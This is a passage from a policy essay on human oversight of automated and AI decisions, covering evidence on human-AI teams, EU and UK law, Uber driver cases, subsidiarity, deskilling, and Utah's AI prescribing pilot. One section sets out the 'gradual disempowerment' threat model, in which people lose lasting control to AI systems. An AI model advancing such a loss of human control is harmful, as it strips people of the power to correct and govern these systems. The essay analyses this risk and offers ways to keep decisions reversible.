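Human supervisors may still be useful. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. The combination usually did better than people alone. But on average it did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small difference.

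The effect of combining people with AI varied with which of the two was better alone. Where people were better, the combination performed 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

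In a trial published the same month, Goh and colleagues (2024) found something similar in medicine. They gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The systems in all these studies are now old. If the pattern holds, adding a human will lower accuracy more often as newer systems become more accurate.

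Suppose software grants or refuses 1,000 benefit claims. A supervisor reviews all of them, corrects half of the software's errors, and mistakenly overturns 5% of its correct decisions.

| Software's errors | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 60 | 30 | 47 | 77 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

She is equally skilled in every row. She improves on poor software, but almost triples the errors of the best software because it gives her so many correct decisions to spoil. If *e* is the software's error rate, *d* the share of errors she corrects and *f* the share of correct decisions she overturns, she reduces the number of errors only when

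*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With the best software, a supervisor would have to overturn no more than about one correct decision in a hundred to avoid increasing the total number of errors. If the office gives wrongful refusals more weight than other errors, a supervisor who mostly corrects wrongful refusals could be worth having even if she increases that total.

Judges seem to differ greatly in how well they override software. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and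 to react less to striking details. Courts would therefore lose accuracy overall if they let every judge override the algorithm, though banning all overrides would also prevent the best judges from improving on it.

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Child welfare workers there use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The workers had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so the finding is a good reason to expect more from supervisors who have their own information than from those who see only the software's output.

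Another option is to use software to direct people's attention. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software scored each breast scan for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, instead of two reading every scan. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists working this way found 29% more cancers, with 44% less reading and no significant increase in false alarms. Radiologists still decided which women to call back. The trial compared radiologists with and without the software, so it can't show whether they did better than the software would have alone.

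### What European and British law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. If such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or because the person affected has consented, Article 22 entitles that person to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision (Covington, *EU AI Act and GDPR*, 2025). The article does not apply if a human makes the decision, so companies have an incentive to appoint a nominal human decision-maker.

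In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, had scored an applicant known as OQ, whom a lender then turned down. When OQ asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the dispute, a low score led to refusal in almost every case. Under this ruling, a bank employee's approval does not by itself show that a human made the decision. The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply.

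In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. One would make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Union adopted in July 2026 to simplify its AI rules, amended the AI Act and two other regulations but not the GDPR.

Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as fully automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The law now lets organisations fully automate most decisions, but Article 22C requires them to tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human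 intervention. Many people will therefore reach a human only if they ask for one after the software has decided. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The EU's AI Act also regulates the design of the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, the design must enable supervisors to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to ensure that supervisors have competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the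 police and border authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*). These uses include recruitment, education, public benefits and the courts. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the duties apply from 2 August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

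Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch. It requires that supervisors be able to stay *aware* of over-reliance, but a radiologist may know about automation bias and still follow a wrong suggestion. Technical standards could set a minimum, but they were still drafts in April 2026, when *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also found no guidance on agents from the EU's AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because people use agents to avoid supervising each step.

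### Uber and its drivers

In 2021, an Amsterdam court had to decide whether Uber's human review was real. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity. It said that two members of a risk team then decided, under protocols that required them to look at other facts, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court accepted this explanation, which the drivers had not contested. Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, as EU Law Analysis (2021) pointed out.

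The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023, concluding that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act" (Turner, 2023). The risk team worked in Kraków, and nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The court had no example of the team contacting a blocked driver and using the conversation to decide whether to close the account. It rejected Uber's claim that trade secrets justified withholding an explanation (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*). That October, a lower court ordered Uber to pay two drivers €584,000 for failing to comply, with €4,000 more for each further day (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*).

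In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a separate complaint from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human."

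Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It has since ended the practices and appealed, and the courts have not yet given a final ruling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

The appeal judgment helps drivers because a company must now show what its reviewers did, and a job title is not enough. But a reviewer who telephoned every driver and wrote careful notes would probably satisfy the court even if they confirmed nearly all the software's mistakes. To know whether honest drivers were keeping their accounts, somebody would have to find out how many closures were wrong and how many of those the reviewers reversed.

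### Green's objection and the reply from design

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them, and that because the policies rely on them anyway, governments may adopt faulty algorithms they would otherwise have to reject. For example, a ministry whose benefits software is unreliable can tell critics that a caseworker checks every decision. When something goes wrong, the caseworker gets the blame and the officials who bought the software keep using it.

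Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the plan. This is a demanding test, and a defender of efficiency could object that agencies rarely have to prove that their unaided caseworkers make good decisions. A long approval process also hurts claimants if the software is better than the caseworkers. But Green's point is that if an agency justifies its software by the presence of a supervisor, it should be able to show that the supervisor makes a difference.

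Researchers who design oversight accept much of the diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues agree that bad oversight creates an illusion of control and that effective oversight is sometimes impossible, but they argue that organisations can do far better than just appointing a supervisor. They define oversight as a deliberate activity with assigned people, training, time and the power to intervene, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The requirements depend on the purpose of the oversight. A person may have to take over when the system fails, find errors in its output or, hardest of all, work with it so well that the two together perform better than either alone.

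They also divide the work. If software checks brain scans for bleeding, a radiologist can correct the report on one patient while a developer watches for a decline in accuracy over thousands of scans. A compliance officer can order retraining when patients' reports reveal a problem. This division answers part of Green's criticism, because the radiologist no longer has to notice patterns that can't be seen in a single case.

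Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to keep supervisors alert. Software could make them pause at important steps, and employers could rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill at the underlying task. These measures take time, which is usually what the organisation wanted to save. They also don't justify using an algorithm for a decision it shouldn't make, so the first half of Green's test remains necessary. A sensible design may still fail in a busy office, so his demand for evidence applies to the new designs as well as the old policies.

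### Measuring whether supervisors catch errors

Airports already collect this kind of evidence. Their X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to a picture of an ordinary bag, and record whether the screener notices. A benefits office could do the same by mixing files with known errors into a caseworker's queue, and intercepting them before any letter goes out. It would record three rates:

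- **Detection:** the share of planted errors that she notices.
- **Correction:** the share that she replaces with the right decision. She may notice an error and still get the answer wrong, or lack the authority to change it.
- **False alarms:** the share of correct decisions that she overturns.

The office can work out whether she reduces errors from the last two and the software's own error rate. It should also compare her results with those of the software alone and of caseworkers working without it, all on the same files. A hundred planted errors would give a rough estimate of the share she catches. If she catches 50, her true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The office would have to repeat the test, since her rates may change as she tires or as the software improves. Planting errors regularly might also help her catch more of them, because people are more likely to spot things they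 see often.

How often supervisors override software is a poor measure of whether they control its decisions. Clerks in Polish job centres could change the category that software gave each unemployed person, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to government figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. One would expect so few changes if the clerks were approving the results without checking them, but also if the software were nearly always right.

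An office can plant only the kinds of mistakes it already knows about. To find others, it could ask experienced caseworkers to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's answers, and then investigate every case where they and the software disagree.

Nevada could have run such a test before it cut the time referees spend on each ruling. If referees catch as many planted errors in five minutes as they do in an hour, the state can justify keeping the savings. If they catch almost none, the software is deciding the appeals, and the state should either give referees more time or tell claimants that the software is making the decisions.

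## Whether deciding for oneself is worth a worse result

A town council may run its buses well enough, but less well than a central AI system would. Efficiency is a reason to let the system run them. Pius XI's rule would keep the council in charge, and that has to be justified to the passengers, who would get a worse service.

Defenders of the council can say that it knows its town better than anybody far away, or that residents gain something by governing themselves, even imperfectly. People often treat these as one reason, but a good enough machine could eliminate the council's advantage in knowledge.

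The economist Wallace Oates defined subsidiarity as assigning a policy to the lowest level of government able to achieve its objectives, and traced the idea to Catholic social philosophy. Drew and Grant, in *Subsidiarity: More Than a Principle of Decentralization*, object that this definition leaves out the principle's moral basis. In their reading of Catholic teaching, good results are welcome, but the principle doesn't depend on them.

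### The argument from local knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made the classic argument from knowledge as part of his case against central economic planning. He thought a body of experts might gather the best scientific knowledge, but not "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A ministry that turns such facts into statistics has to group things whose differences may matter. Hayek concluded that planners must leave these decisions to the "man on the spot".

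Oates applied similar reasoning to public services. Wallis and Oates observe in *Decentralization in the Public Sector* that towns want different things, but central governments typically provide much the same level of service everywhere. According to Oates's decentralisation theorem, local provision is at least as efficient as uniform central provision if it costs no more. The theorem also assumes no spillovers, which are effects on people outside the town (*Optimal fiscal federalism*).

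An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. The town of Alder wants 2 evening buses an hour and the town of Birch wants 6. Each town's loss is the square of the gap between the number of buses it wants and the number it gets, so a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1. A central government sets the same number for both towns. Each town's council knows its town but still misses by 1. A central AI system sets a separate number for each town and misses by 0.5 in each.

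| Who decides | Alder gets | Birch gets | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government, one level for both | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| The two councils | 3 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Central AI system | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

Hayek and Oates would choose the councils over the central government, and the councils did get better results. But they did so only because the central government treated both towns alike. Once a central body can tailor the service to each town, the argument from knowledge favours whichever decision-maker makes the smaller error, which is now the machine. On these figures, the only remaining reason to choose the councils is the value of self-government.

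*Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* grants that a fully informed central government could conceivably vary its services place by place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI could make this realistic, because it turns local know-how into data that can be sent elsewhere and lets one decision-maker process far more of it. As an early example, they cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

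In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the business does better when they own their shops, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If the knowledge can travel, central ownership is certain to do better when

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which running both shops together multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of that return she could get without headquarters. If she could get half of it alone, central ownership is sure to be better when λ is above 2.5, and it may be better at lower values too.

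### What the councils could still know

The comparison between the councils and the machine may be unfair, because the councils decided without one. Hayek wrote that knowledge and decisions can be brought together either by sending all the knowledge to a central authority or by sending local people the extra information they need. AI makes both easier. If each council used the same software and also missed by 0.5, the councils would lose 0.5 in total, the same as the central system.

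Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can strengthen local deciders in this way, but still expect central control to prevail where local decisions depend heavily on one another. If passengers change buses between Alder and Birch, for instance, somebody has to match the timetables. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also think people keep an advantage in rare situations and where tastes are unusual, but expect it to shrink.

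A town's wishes may also change while it is deciding. Suppose night-shift nurses tell a council meeting how they get home, and Alder comes to want 3 buses instead of 2. A system that aims at 2 would deliver what the town used to want. It could learn the new figure only after the meeting, and fewer nurses would probably come to a meeting that settled nothing. Better software wouldn't remove this part of the knowledge argument, because some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people have to make a choice.

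### Five theories of why decisions should stay low

If the system still does better than well-equipped councils, the case for the councils depends on why self-government matters. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) compares five theories of subsidiarity, roughly in order of how much authority each leaves with the smaller body. The last column of the table below applies each theory to the buses.

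| Theory | Why the smaller body decides | Main weakness | Who runs the buses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althusius, an early theorist of federalism | Communities support their members, and form a state by agreement | It sets no standard for how a community treats its members | The councils, unless both agree to hand over |
| American confederalists | Local vetoes protect people from a central tyrant | Local majorities can be tyrants too | The councils, since either can veto |
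| Economic federalism | Services should match the wishes of those who benefit | It takes people's wishes and unequal starting points as given | The central system |
| Catholic personalism | People develop by acting freely with others | It relies on a disputed view of the good life | The councils, with help, while they cope |
| Liberal contractualism | People have an interest in controlling institutions that shape their lives | Other arrangements might serve that interest as well | Anyone whom residents can effectively control |

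Follesdal's book *Subsidiarity* draws a broader distinction between versions of subsidiarity that protect smaller bodies from interference and versions that promote the interests of individuals. The first kind gives Alder's council the strongest protection, but it would protect a cruel council as well as a kind one. Defenders of apartheid in South Africa drew on the tradition that goes back to Althusius. Follesdal finds the second kind easier to justify but concedes that it gives subsidiarity weaker support.

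That concession matters for AI. If Alder's council is valuable because of what it does for residents, its defenders must show that it gives residents something a better bus service can't replace.

### Measuring the value of deciding

In the example, each council loses 1 and the central system loses 0.25 per town, so keeping the councils is worthwhile only if self-government is worth at least 0.75 to each town. That minimum rises quickly as a council gets worse. A council that misses by 3 loses 9, which leaves the town 8.75 worse off than under the central system. If Alder values self-government at 2, it should keep its council unless the council misses by more than 1.5. Pius would have objected to this calculation because he considered taking over a smaller group's work a wrong, not merely a loss to be weighed against other losses.

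Economists have tried to measure how much people value deciding for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) had people play ten games in which they could keep a decision about a project or delegate it to a partner. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to pay for, and more effort made success more likely. Each player stated the lowest effort by the partner at which they would delegate. At that level of effort, the player should be indifferent between deciding and delegating, and each option amounts to a lottery with known odds and prizes.

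Later the players put a price on the same lotteries without being told where they came from. On average, they valued the lotteries from delegation 16.7% more, which shows that they had demanded a better deal before giving up control. Most players demanded such a premium, and it grew with the stakes. It was also higher when the partner's interests were closer to the player's own, which suggests that people would still be reluctant to hand decisions to an AI system built to share their aims.

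Experiments in France and Japan then tested three possible motives: power, independence from others and self-reliance. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports that only self-reliance explained a significant part of the value people place on deciding for themselves. If people mainly disliked being controlled by another person, they might not mind software that has no will of its own, but if they want to rely on themselves, they have a reason to mind software too.

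In a negotiation experiment, people preferred an AI adviser to an AI delegate, although delegating would have earned them more (*Choose Your Agent*, 2026). Those who chose the adviser wanted to stay in control, and those who chose the delegate wanted less mental work.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about delegating 45 everyday and professional tasks to AI. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication tasks than those involving physical or mental health. They were less willing where they expected to lose personal fulfilment, and many wanted AI to do most of the work while they kept the final say. These are stated preferences from people who had already used AI, so they don't show what anyone would give up to make a decision themselves.

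The evidence is about individuals and doesn't apply well to a town. Each player in the experiment controlled the whole decision, but a resident of a town with 10,000 voters has almost no control over what the town decides. If nine councillors plan the buses themselves and do it worse than an AI system would, they may get most of the satisfaction of deciding, while a cleaner who never attends a meeting waits longer for the bus.

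Drew and Grant offer a better defence of the town. They argue that working together has value beyond its results, and that people in small associations can see the effects of their cooperation. They also fear a society with nothing between individuals and the state, in which individuals come to depend on the state. The cleaner could share these benefits, but only if the town really involves its residents. If no residents attend council meetings, the council has a much weaker claim to keep control of the buses when it runs them badly.

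### Where the value gives way

Self-government doesn't give a town the right to impose its mistakes on others, for instance by polluting a shared river. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli discuss a harder case, in which one province cuts its taxes and attracts businesses from its neighbours. The neighbours call this a harm because they can no longer afford their welfare services, but the province disagrees because it rejects redistribution as an aim. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as harm before applying this limit on self-government, and a central authority that decides this alone can justify almost any intervention.

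Residents may also need protection from their own town. James Madison argued in the debates over the American constitution that a majority can oppress others more easily in a small community than in a large one. If Alder's council sends buses only to the streets where most people voted for it, residents of the other streets aren't governing themselves in any useful sense. An outside system that served every street would take power from the majority, but hardly any from the residents the council had left out.

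Children are a different kind of exception. When a mother chooses her son's cancer treatment, she is deciding for someone else, so her interest in governing her own life can't justify a treatment that is more likely to fail. Her authority needs another basis, such as her knowledge of her son or the view that caring for him should be a parent's job. The son's own interest in deciding also counts, partly because he needs practice. This is a very poor reason to let a six-year-old refuse chemotherapy, but a good reason to let him choose an after-school club, even if it turns out to be disappointing.

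In an emergency, the harm from delay can outweigh the value of deciding for oneself. If the river is rising, Alder's residents give up little by letting a regional system direct the buses, and they could die if they stop to debate the route. As with any emergency substitution, the system should return control of the buses to the residents once the danger has passed.

### Whether people lose the skill

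People can take a decision back from an AI system only if someone is still able to make it. Some of the best evidence on whether people keep this ability comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

The 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 unassisted procedures. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, the study compared the three months before the doctors' centres adopted the software with the three months after. The review searched for direct evidence of such skill loss, found only this study and calls the result an early signal.

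A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI software and then stopped. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

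| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result was different because the doctors were still using the software in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work. The loss may therefore fade once the software is gone.

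The Norwegian result is reassuring about the experienced doctors, though six people are too few to be conclusive. It is harder to interpret for the inexperienced doctors, who should have improved over the roughly two years they took part, so steady results could hide some lost learning. Three of these seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study of six doctors, found instead that those who had trained with the software later did better independent work.

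In all these studies, the software pointed things out, but the doctors still did the colonoscopies, steering the instrument and judging what they saw. Full delegation removes that practice. If Alder's council hands over its buses for ten years, it will be more like a doctor who hasn't done a colonoscopy for ten years, and none of the studies tested that.

### Many reasonable handovers

Each handover of a service to an AI system can be justified on its own, yet together they can leave a town unable to reverse any of them. Suppose the town of Alder runs 20 services, each with one experienced officer. A central system would run every service slightly better, but an officer leaves each time the council hands one over. To take any service back, the council needs at least five experienced officers to train new staff. After fifteen handovers, it has five. The sixteenth brings the same small gain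 as the first, but it leaves only four officers, so the council can no longer reverse any of the sixteen. The council will not notice this difference if it considers each service separately.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole, without any AI system seizing power. In outline, their argument runs:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers and thinkers.
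2. AI can replace those contributions one by one, wherever it is cheaper or better.
3. A system that needs people less has less reason to serve them. A government that lives on workers' taxes, for instance, needs healthy and educated workers.
4. Firms and states that refuse to hand over fall behind those that don't.
5. Lost influence in one area makes it harder to resist in others, since economic power shapes both politics and culture.
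6. People could therefore lose control of their societies for good, although nobody chose this.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline can begin before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to overtake translators, they won't train as translators, and fewer people will be able to translate or check translations. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People might lose influence compared with AI while growing richer, or they might lose even the power to secure their own basic needs.

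The competitive pressure in the fourth step is the hardest part for defenders of local decisions to answer. Alder's residents might value their council enough to accept worse buses, but if Birch hands over its services and halves its taxes, Alder's employers may move there. Alder's residents would then lose much more by governing themselves than they had agreed to. Rost described how a successful system's remit grows through one democratic vote after another, and competition would make each of those votes more likely to pass.

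*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, argues that people will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from AI working alone. If the humans in these teams let the AI's values shape their work, and the teams still win on cost or quality, important work could gradually reflect less of what people value, even though a human remains involved in all of it.

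The argument depends on its last step, that the loss of control becomes permanent, because people have always delegated without losing control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. Disempowerment is permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, noting that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause in that progress would give towns and states time to notice what they had lost, but relying on one would be unwise.

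A town should therefore protect its power to reverse a handover, and it can do so without giving up much. Alder could count its remaining officers before each vote, or run its own buses for one month a year. Passengers would have better service for the other eleven months, and the council would find out whether it could still run the buses.

### The time that delegation frees

Defenders of efficiency have a strong reply. Nobody can decide everything, and a council that spends its evenings on bus timetables has less time to decide whether to build houses on the common. If the system sets the timetables, residents can govern themselves where it matters more to them, so delegation would serve self-government.

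People's preferences support this reply. The participants in Wheeler and colleagues' survey didn't want to keep every decision for themselves, and those who chose an AI delegate in the negotiation experiment did so for the relief. A person also doesn't become less free by handing over their tax return, as long as they chose to and can change their mind.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that AI will follow the pattern of earlier automation. When machines took over farm work, people moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, and employers and governments still needed them. If AI can also do the jobs people would move to next, they may gain free time but no new role in which others depend on them.

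This objection answers only part of the reply. Whether or not anybody needs their work, people can make choices that matter to them, such as how to bring up their children or what to sing in the choir. But these choices give them no leverage over a government or a company. Alder's residents could lead full and self-directed lives at home and still be unable to get the bus route changed.

The reply also assumes that the council stops delegating when it reaches the decisions its residents care about most. Housing matters more than the timetables, but a mistake about it also does more harm, so the efficiency argument for giving it to a better decider is stronger. Someone who wants the council to spend its freed evenings on housing must therefore be willing to keep that decision in the town even if the system would make it better.

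## Subsidiarity as a test, tried on four decisions

A council that wants to keep housing decisions for people and leave bus timetables to an AI system needs a way to tell such cases apart. Neither the papal texts nor EU law contains a procedure for dividing decisions between people and machines. The six questions below are new and combine parts of both traditions with the objections to them.

1. **Holder.** Whose decision is it now?
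2. **Objective.** What should the decision achieve, in words that don't already name the winner?
3. **Help.** Can the holder achieve it well enough with help that leaves the decision in place?
4. **Gain.** If not, what would delegation add, and who has to prove it?
5. **Return.** Can the holder take the decision back, and will the holder still be able to make it?
6. **Reasons.** Who explains the decision, and who can object?

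The question of help comes before the question of gain so that the machine has to outperform a well-equipped human. If the holder can manage with help, the decision stays with them and the question of gain is skipped. The questions about return and reasons apply to whatever arrangement the first four questions produce.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In Utah's pilot, run by Nolla Health, an adult with acne fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a first prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month. The software can choose only from an approved list of creams and other treatments for the skin. It must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases, according to the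 Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

Physicians' control loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the software prescribes and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

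A licensed prescriber holds this decision, together with the patient who agrees to the treatment. State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements for its earlier refill pilot and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. A state can waive only its own rules, as the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology. It is still unclear whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs federal review.

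**Objective.** People with mild acne should get suitable treatment soon, at a price they can afford, and anyone who needs a doctor should reach one. This is a fairer objective than "prescriptions without a doctor", which would settle in advance whether a doctor should be involved.

In the first stage, the software already helps without taking over the decision. It writes a draft, two physicians decide, and the patient gets a cream without visiting an office. Patients therefore get most of what the company promises before the software prescribes anything on its own. If each physician spends two minutes on a draft, an hour of physicians' time covers 15 patients. The state would need to know whether a shortage of physicians' time is keeping patients waiting or raising the price.

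**Gain.** Utah puts the burden of proof on the company, as it should. But its benchmarks measure whether the software is safe enough to prescribe alone, not what patients gain from removing physician approval. The agreement benchmark isn't very demanding, since Nolla reports that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality. In Utah's early data from a separate pilot for refills, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If software chose better treatments than most physicians do, physicians would agree with it less often, and it might fail the benchmark.

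The pilot does well on **return**. An agreement's first term can't exceed 12 months, the state may grant at most two one-year extensions, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours and go back to full physician review. Utah's doctors also still treat acne in their own practices, so they keep the skill.

**Reasons.** A named physician is responsible for each prescription. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must self-insure or hold a policy that covers harm from the AI.

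Under this test, the software may now draft prescriptions for every eligible patient. It may prescribe alone once the company has shown that it does so safely and that waiting for approval keeps people from treatment.

The test does not determine which institution should decide whether to run such a pilot, and Utah has already had a dispute about this. Another company, Doctronic, runs the refill pilot, which serves people with chronic conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend it. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The state declined the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that physicians were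 still reviewing every refill and that the board's role is advisory. The department also invited the board to review the pilot's data.

Either side could appeal to subsidiarity, the board because it is closer to medical practice and the AI office because it reports to a legislature that patients elect. Utah's statute settles the dispute in favour of the office and the licensing division, which must both sign any agreement.

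### Refusing a welfare benefit

In the benefits office from the efficiency argument, caseworkers decide disability claims, but software could decide them instead. By law the decision belongs to the office, and a caseworker makes it in the office's name. If the office buys the software and chooses its settings, the decision stays at the same level, so subsidiarity gives little guidance on whether the caseworker or the software should make it. It gives more guidance if a ministry or a contractor runs one system for every office in the country.

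The objective, as in the discussion of EU law, is to pay every entitled claimant within a month and to pay nobody else. Caseworkers may be able to achieve it with help. Suppose a caseworker has 50 hours for 100 claims, or 30 minutes each. If the software grants the 70 clearest claims, she has 100 minutes for each of the other 30. She decides all the refusals and has time to telephone a claimant whose medical report is missing.

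A ministry that wanted the software to refuse claims as well would have to show what that adds, with separate figures for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants. The office should also send caseworkers some of the clear claims, so that they remember what an ordinary claim looks like and could decide all claims themselves again.

The question about reasons decides the case. A claimant who gets the money seldom needs an explanation, but one who is refused needs reasons in order to appeal, and may not appeal even then. In the earlier example, the software wrongly refused 5 people in 100, and half of them never appealed. Even if the appeal body never made a mistake, 2.5 people in 100 would wrongly go without the money. If a caseworker checked each refusal before it took effect and caught half the mistakes, only 1.25 would. A legal right to human review on request doesn't help people who don't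 ask for it.

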